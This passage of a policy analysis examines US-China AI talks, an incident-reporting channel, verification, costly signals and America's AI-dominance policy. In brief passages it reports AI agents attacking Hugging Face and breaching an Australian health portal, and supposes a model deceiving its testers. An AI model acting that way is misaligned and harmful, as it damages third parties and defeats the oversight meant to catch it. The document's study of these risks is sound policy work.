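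It is unclear whether the November round took place. VOA had reported that it was likely to happen during or around the Shenzhen gathering, and HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) quoted Bessent saying the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. But Xinhua's account mentions no separate AI session, and neither do the reports of what Bessent and Trump said afterwards. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the round.

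Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Both governments have said the leaders intend to attend each other's summits, but neither the September list nor Xinhua's account of Shenzhen includes an AI agenda for Miami. The guardrails and the action plan are the obvious candidates for discussion. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that summits were unlikely to bring "any substantive change" in relations.

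### An incident channel on paper

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but the governments have published almost nothing about how it would work. The White House document names no agency to run it and does not define an incident, as the Arabic news site Arab48 noted. Berkowitz adds that nobody has said what each side would have to tell the other. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel, according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026).

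American experts have suggested how to fill the gaps. Paul Triolo told VOA that each side would need technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institutions. He thought one likely reason to use the channel was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would have the channel cover accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks. She wanted news of any threat to nuclear command systems to reach the two leaders quickly.

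These definitions would classify the incidents of 2026 differently. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. That breach would not meet Triolo's test, because the portal was in neither the US nor China.

A good definition would not help if the government didn't know what had happened. OpenAI says that its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but that it did not realise they were probably responsible until 20 July. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to a state office. So Washington could easily learn of an American accident after Beijing had noticed its effects.

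Still, the channel doesn't depend on either side's good intentions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government loses 5 points in embarrassment if it admits an accident, and 50 if it says nothing and the other side mistakes the accident for an attack. It should send a warning whenever the chance of such a mistake is above 10%. A government that wants to contain China would reach the same conclusion as a sincere one, since neither wants retaliation for an attack it didn't make.

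By the same calculation, a government has little reason to report that a model deceived its testers inside a closed laboratory, because the other side is unlikely to find out. The channel would mostly carry news of accidents that the other side was likely to discover anyway, and Sisson's research accidents would be the hardest to get anyone to report.

Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe a warning. An attacker could use the channel to call its attack an accident. Suppose a government would say "this was an accident" with probability 0.9 after a real accident and 0.7 after an attack. If Beijing had thought an accident and an attack equally likely, the message would raise its estimate of an accident only from 50% to 56%. Server logs would be more convincing because they are harder to fake, but they could reveal how the developer's systems work. Triolo thinks the channel's survival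 in tense periods will depend on how the two sides protect such information.

### Safety in parallel

In his proposal "AI safety in parallel", Matt Sheehan explains why an agreement like this can succeed without trust. He expects each country to make the most important decisions domestically, out of national and political self-interest. Talks can help each side make its own systems safer and see what the other is doing. He argues that if Americans know nothing about Chinese safeguards, they will assume that China has none and is racing recklessly, and Chinese officials will assume the same about the United States.

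Sheehan calls trust between the two governments "both unrealistic and unnecessary". He wants each to gain confidence in the other's understanding of the risks rather than in its intentions. He would also keep chips out of the talks. Advanced AI changes constantly, so making it safe takes sustained effort, which he doubts a government would make as a reluctant favour to a rival. If Chinese officials are only interested in trading safety measures for looser export controls, he thinks Washington should walk away.

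The record since 2024 mostly supports him. The two governments have agreed on things each wanted for its own reasons, and their leaders met despite the chip dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of CSET thinks the realistic goal is only to discuss how each side sees the risks and what it can do within its own system.

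But self-interest does not lead a country to take every precaution that would benefit it. Suppose that halting large training runs would reduce a country's expected harm from accidents by 5 points. The country would also lose 8 points in position if its rival kept training, but only 2 if the rival stopped too. Each country would then be 3 points better off if both halted, but a country that halted alone would be 3 points worse off. Even a government that saw no benefit in overtaking its rival would halt only if it thought the rival was more likely than not to halt too.

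Sheehan accepts part of this objection. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and writes that his approach might "prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops. A government that wants deeper limits has to give its rival some reason to expect compliance. It can try to change the rival's opinion of its intentions or let the rival check what it does.

### What verification can replace

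The United States and the Soviet Union used verification this way in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived near a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By the middle of 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Each country could check whether the other's missiles were gone, so neither had to decide whether the other was sincere.

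Inspections have to be good enough to deter the government that would gain most from cheating. Suppose a sincere US government gains 20 points from breaking a limit undetected and loses 50 if China finds out. It will keep to the limit if inspectors catch more than about 29% of violations. If a government that wants to contain China gains 60 points from undetected cheating and loses the same 50 if caught, inspectors have to catch more than about 55% to make both kinds of government comply.

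This works only if inspectors can detect a violation before the cheater benefits from it. A missile is large and takes time to build. Inspectors can also count the chips in a data centre fairly easily, but they cannot yet reliably tell what the chips are computing. A developer that finished a secret training run in three months could have its new model before an inspector noticed.

Even perfect inspections would do little to reduce China's suspicion of containment, because inspectors can confirm that Washington is obeying a rule but not why it proposed the rule. Suppose the US is six months ahead and both countries stop training for a year, with inspectors in every data centre confirming that the Americans have kept their word. China would still be six months behind, and a US government that wanted to keep it there would have complied just as willingly. If Beijing initially thought there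 was a 30% chance that Washington was sincere, it should still think so after the inspections.

Chinese officials do not always need to know why Washington is proposing a limit on AI. If Chinese testers can reproduce the behaviour that frightens the Americans, China has its own reason to want a limit. Its officials can also work out for themselves how a fixed rule would affect the gap between the two countries. They might accept a three-month halt because they judge the danger to be worse than three more months in second place, even if they think Washington has selfish reasons for suggesting it.

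Motives become important when an agreement leaves decisions for later, because inspectors cannot check decisions that have not been made. Someone may have to lower the threshold for a dangerous model, decide whether an experiment counts as training, or say when a halt should end. A government trying to contain China could use each of these decisions to keep China behind without breaking the rules.

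A government can send a signal by offering to accept inspections, as Gorbachev did in 1985. But a government that expects to benefit from a rule as written has nothing to hide, so its offer shows only that it intends to comply.

### Which agreements need a costly signal?

| Agreement | Would each side want it anyway? | Can the other side check compliance? | Does it need a costly signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
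| Incident channel | Yes, for accidents the other side would probably notice | Partly | No |
| Exchange of general testing methods | Yes | Yes, by trying them | No |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Probably | No | No, though the promise adds little |
| Human involvement in all military decisions | Less clearly | No | Yes, if either side is to rely on it |
| Training halt of fixed length | Only if the other side halts too | Not reliably yet | Yes, until inspections improve |
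| Lasting limit with adjustable terms | Only if it expects fair treatment later | Only the rules already in force | Yes |

A promise like the nuclear one would not be enough for military decisions more broadly, because armies have a reason to break it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. An army that accepted slower decisions to keep a human in the loop would worry that its opponent had not done the same.

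Better inspections could eventually largely replace costly signals for a fixed halt, but not for a lasting limit, because China would be accepting American influence over decisions that have not yet been made. Washington could reduce the need for trust by settling more of those decisions in advance or by giving China an equal say in them.

The inspections also require some trust at the start. Chinese experts already worry that foreign testers would gather intelligence on Chinese companies, and inspectors in data centres could learn much more. A government that expects containment may therefore refuse the inspections that would make trust unnecessary. Washington could offer to let Chinese inspectors into an American data centre first. That would be a costly signal if a government trying to protect its lead would rather keep the site closed.

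## Is any of these signals compatible with a US policy of AI dominance?

President Trump made AI dominance official policy on 23 January 2025, three days after he returned to office. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) commits the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order defines AI but not dominance, and it mentions neither China nor exports. Much of it deals with President Biden's AI order, which Trump had already revoked. It required officials to review all government actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that obstructed the new policy.

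In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the White House said that Biden had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on AI companies and that these threatened American technological leadership. The administration has therefore treated duties on developers as a danger to dominance from the start. But whether a particular signal contradicts the policy depends on what dominance means, and officials have used the word in three ways.

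### Sales, lead or denial?

Sometimes dominance means that the rest of the world uses American systems. The US government says on the website for its July 2025 *AI Action Plan* that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards. In the plan (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), it promises to export American chips, models, software and standards to every country willing to join an American alliance. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted to ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology" (White House, 2025).

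The Commerce Department used "dominance" in the same sense in May 2025, when it dropped Biden's Diffusion Rule and promised a simpler rule that "ensures American AI dominance", according to Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that American chipmakers had argued that limits on sales would push some countries to buy Chinese technology instead.

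Dominance can also mean having better AI than anyone else. The plan's first section opens by saying that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and it says companies must be free of "bureaucratic red tape". It leaves some room for rules, since it says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, although the White House later fought several state laws.

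In its harshest sense, dominance means keeping the technology from rivals. In the plan, the White House says that computing power enables both "economic dynamism" and new military capabilities, so denying it to foreign adversaries is a matter of geostrategic competition as well as national security. A Chinese official who suspects that Washington wants to slow China's economy as well as its military could quote this passage. The White House also proposes new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, and tariffs or other pressure on allies that sell what the United States withholds. In his foreword, quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a goal that a lead of a few months over China would hardly meet.

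US officials usually combine sharing AI with trusted countries and keeping it from adversaries. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler promised both when the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule, and BIS paired them again when it restricted rented chips in November 2026. On the same day, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

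The goals of selling American chips and denying them to rivals conflict most directly over China, because a Chinese company that buys an American chip increases American sales but also becomes more capable. Trump has pursued both goals. The day after BIS restricted rented chips, he defended exports of less advanced ones, saying, "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

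### Trump on guardrails

In September 2026 Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia. He suggested that critics of AI were helping people who did not want it to succeed, possibly including China.

Trump sounded more flexible on 8 November, after his party had lost both houses of Congress. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS's 60 Minutes, as quoted in The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He also claimed that China "has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. This is false, because China has required developers to register and test their public chatbots since 2023.

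On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," as quoted in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Xi asked the same day for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, but China's account of their meeting describes no agreed mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

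The interview and the speech are compatible if Trump accepts light American rules and rejects international ones. Even then, a halt to training would be hard to reconcile with both. A halt that continued only if China joined would address his worry about coming second, but he might call it globalist regulation. If Congress imposed a halt regardless of what China did, the rule would be purely American, but the United States could lose its lead.

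### Three signals against three meanings

| Signal | Selling American systems worldwide | Keeping a lead in capability | Denying rivals the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding limits on US developers | Partly compatible. Testing may reassure buyers, but a halt leaves companies selling older models | Testing is compatible because it costs little speed. A halt or a ceiling on training conflicts because it shrinks the gap | Compatible. China gets no extra chips |
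| Export controls that do not cite AI safety | Compatible. The same buyers get the same chips | Compatible. US developers lose nothing | Compatible. BIS can refuse the same licences on other grounds |
| Reciprocal access for evaluation | Partly compatible. Good results may help sales, but China gains a say in test standards | Supervised tests are compatible because they transfer little. Handing over weights conflicts | Partly compatible. Chinese testers get to use a closed American model, but only briefly |

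Pre-release testing is more compatible with the policy than the talk of red tape suggests. In the Action Plan, the White House asks CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, and Trump signed a voluntary testing programme in June. Congress would only have to make the programme compulsory. A halt is incompatible with the goal of having "the most powerful AI systems in the world" because it would let China catch up.

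Even a halt is compatible with a policy of denying China advanced AI. A government that cared only about denial could stop its own developers for months while keeping every export control. Amodei's plan is roughly this combination. A halt would therefore show Beijing that Washington was willing to give up part of its lead, but not that it had stopped trying to slow China down.

Reciprocal access could even help the United States keep its lead. American testers would see closed Chinese models, and the plan directs intelligence agencies to learn more about foreign frontier projects. The conflict with sales is less obvious. The White House wants American standards to spread along with American products, and it directs diplomats to counter Chinese influence in standards bodies. If CAISI and a Chinese institute wrote tests together, China would get some of the equal standing that Cai Cuihong asks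 for, and Washington would lose some control over the rules.

Dropping the safety justification for chip controls passes every test in the table because it changes nothing the administration wants. For the same reason, it gives Beijing almost no information. A signal counts as evidence against containment only if the US gives up part of its lead or part of its ability to deny China technology, so giving up sales alone would be expensive but uninformative.

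Easing a chip control, by contrast, weakens the effort to deny China chips, but Trump can defend it as a way to sell American products. It is therefore probably the easiest real concession to fit into the declared policy of AI dominance. However, as with the H200, that defence also gives Beijing a reason to discount the concession.

### Does contradicting the policy make a signal stronger?

A president who limits American developers after promising AI dominance is easier to criticize than one who never made the promise, because opponents can quote his own executive order against him. One could argue that taking this greater political risk makes the limits a more credible signal.

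Reversing a declared policy of AI dominance would embarrass a president about equally whether or not he wanted to contain China, so the embarrassment does little to show whether he does. But a president who declared dominance to keep China behind would also have to give up that aim, while one who declared it to please voters would lose only some pride. A reversal is better evidence to the extent that it reveals this difference.

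The opposing argument is that Washington has already published the best evidence of its intentions. Trump signed the order on AI dominance, his officials wrote a plan to carry it out, and they have since tightened controls on chips. Given that record, a concession would look to Beijing like a pause in the policy rather than a change of mind.

Both arguments can be true at once. In the earlier example, a costly step raised Beijing's estimate that Washington is sincere from 30% to 77%. Suppose a sincere government would declare a policy of dominance with probability 0.4, and one seeking to contain China would do so with probability 0.9. If Washington had first made that declaration, the estimate would have fallen from 30% to 16%. The declaration also makes the costly step harder for both kinds of government, so the probability of taking it might fall from 0.4 to 0.2 for the sincere one and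 from 0.05 to 0.01 for the other. If Washington takes the step anyway, the estimate rises to 79%. The step is much stronger evidence of sincerity after the declaration, but nearly all of the extra strength is needed to offset the declaration's effect on the estimate.

The result depends on how likely a sincere government was to declare dominance. If that probability was 0.7 instead of 0.4, the declaration cuts the estimate only to 25%, and the step then raises it to 87%. The higher probability may be closer to the truth, though Chinese officials may disagree. American voters like to hear that their country is winning, and Biden's officials also wrote that national security required the United States to keep its lead.

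In either case, Beijing could still worry that a concession is temporary. If it thought there was a 40% chance that Washington would return to its declared policy before the concession did China any good, the 79% would fall to about 48%. This risk of reversal matters a great deal for a promise, but much less for a completed step, such as a halt that has ended or a delivery of chips.

### Keeping the lead and promising not to use it

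Patell and Guest propose a strategy they call restraint, which does not require the United States to give up any of its lead. The United States would commit not to threaten another state's survival, even if it gained AI systems that made this easy. They distinguish restraint from keeping a balance of power in AI and from not building superintelligence, both of which would limit the lead.

Proponents of this restraint argue that it would benefit the United States, even though critics consider it an undue concession to adversaries, because a frightened rival might start a war to stop the country from getting too far ahead. They point out that during the Cold War Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war. Restraint is compatible with all three meanings of dominance, because Washington could sell its systems everywhere, keep the best ones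 and deny China every chip, as long as it did not use the resulting power to destroy the Chinese state.

One proposed measure uses model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how they want an AI system to behave. The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, for instance in the UN Charter. Developers could write the same principle into their specifications and train their models to follow it, so that a model would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. A public procedure for changing the specifications would make it harder to drop the principle quietly.

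Patell and Guest see serious problems with a sovereignty clause. Training does not reliably make models obey their specifications, and anyone who has a model's weights can undo the training cheaply. China would have to believe that the known American models still followed the clause and that there was no secret model without it. A model that respected sovereignty might also help build a successor that did not. They therefore treat the clause as a modest signal and think a real guarantee would need technical breakthroughs.

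The Defense Department has already penalised Anthropic for limiting the use of its models, and a developer that told its models to refuse some military orders could expect similar treatment. If the department instead asked for models that refuse such orders, the reversal would be visible and fairly convincing.

Another measure, suggested by Patell and Guest, is a law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. The Constitution requires Congress to approve a war, but presidents have often ordered limited attacks without asking first. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and, with some exceptions, to stop within 60 days. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the time limit did not apply to air strikes in Libya because they were not "hostilities". Under the proposed law, members of Congress could object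 before a surprise attack, and a president who ignored them would face a stronger political backlash.

Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary war powers wording would cover an attack with advanced AI. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An AI-driven attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Covert operations are another gap, because in "extraordinary circumstances" a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders and keep the wider committees uninformed indefinitely. Congress has considered several war powers reform bills since 2014, but none of those that Patell and Guest cite became law.

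The new Congress may be more interested. In CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), Trump said he did not disagree with Vice President JD Vance, who blamed the war with Iran for the Republican defeat. But Trump also said emphatically that he would fight the war again, so he would probably veto a law that constrained him. Such a law would also have the same weakness as domestic AI rules, because Beijing would see that Congress had passed it with Iran in mind.

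### A different complaint

Restraint addresses the fear that the United States will one day use AI to destroy China's government or make it helpless. The containment complaint is mostly about restrictions on technology. The Fudan researchers want a dependable supply of chips, and Cai does not want security used as an excuse to restrict civilian AI. Washington could fully keep a promise of restraint while Chinese companies lost their customers and Chinese developers fell further behind each year.

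The promise could still help indirectly. A country that does not expect an attack has less reason to treat every month of the American lead as a danger. Some Chinese officials may want chips mainly for security, and restraint would make second place easier for them to accept. It would not do so for officials who want China to be rich and respected, or who think Washington has no right to decide how far China may develop.

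The two governments might also disagree about what the promise covers. Patell and Guest limit it to threats against a state's survival, so it would still allow sanctions, pressure on allies and chip controls. China's minister of state security worries about AI that undermines political and ideological security, but Americans might regard the output of such AI as free speech. And a model that respected sovereignty would need instructions about Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory.

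In one of their more speculative ideas, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. The same collateral could also address the complaint about being held back if it secured a promise to supply chips. If Washington cut off the supply early, the host would let Chinese companies use the chips it held. A government seeking to contain China would dislike these terms much more than a sincere one would. However, Patell and Guest admit that such schemes are far outside normal security policy, and BIS has just issued a 132-page rule intended to stop Chinese companies from using American chips abroad.

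### Who speaks for Washington?

Beijing also has to work out which part of the administration is sending a signal. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised the Commerce Department for failing to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He said Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted to act for months, but "Commerce has the pen", according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Megaspeed has said there is no evidence that it shipped chips illegally. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who reportedly resisted tighter limits on chip sales to China, has agreed to testify to the Senate on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief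 Lutnick*.

Two days after Bessent's remarks, BIS attributed its rule on rented chips to other agencies, which WilmerHale took as a sign of an "interagency split". Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called this unprecedented and thought the public disagreement sent China an ambiguous message, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*.

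The dispute makes both friendly and hostile acts harder to interpret. Trump said Lutnick may have held back on Megaspeed to avoid an escalation with China. Chinese officials could take the delay as goodwill, a favour to Nvidia or slow paperwork. Bessent is even harder to read, because he leads the AI talks with China while his department helped write the chip rule. Bessent and Rubio, whose State Department had also worked on the rule, sat beside Trump when he called Xi a friend in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times.

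Infighting between departments makes even a good signal less convincing. If there is a 10% chance that this rivalry would produce the costly step regardless of what the president wanted, the step raises Beijing's estimate to only 58%, instead of 77%. Infighting would weaken the signal less if both departments publicly endorsed the step, and less still if the step were a law, because no single department could claim or disown it.

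China may prefer to deal with individual US officials despite the dominance policy. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, has said that Xi's officials should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team. But a concession won this way would depend on who held which job, so it would be weak evidence about American policy as a whole.

### January 2029

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and his successor could revoke his orders as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's. A policy might not survive even if the next president shared its aims. In January 2025 Biden signed a second AI order, on infrastructure for America's economic competitiveness in AI. Trump broadly shared that aim, but according to Counsel Stack he revoked the order six months later, on the day he published the Action Plan.

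Beijing has little reason to expect a new president to drop the dominance policy, although one could, because it is only an executive order. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats are signalling that they will press for stricter chip controls when they take over Congress in January. A Chinese official could reasonably expect a concession by Trump to end in 2029 and the competition to continue.

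This discount would weaken a promise of restraint most, because the promise concerns how the United States will behave once it is far stronger, which may well be under a later president. A lasting limit on training has a similar problem unless Congress writes it into law. Short measures are less affected, because Trump has just over two years left, enough time to complete a six-week halt or several rounds of joint testing, and his successor could not undo either.
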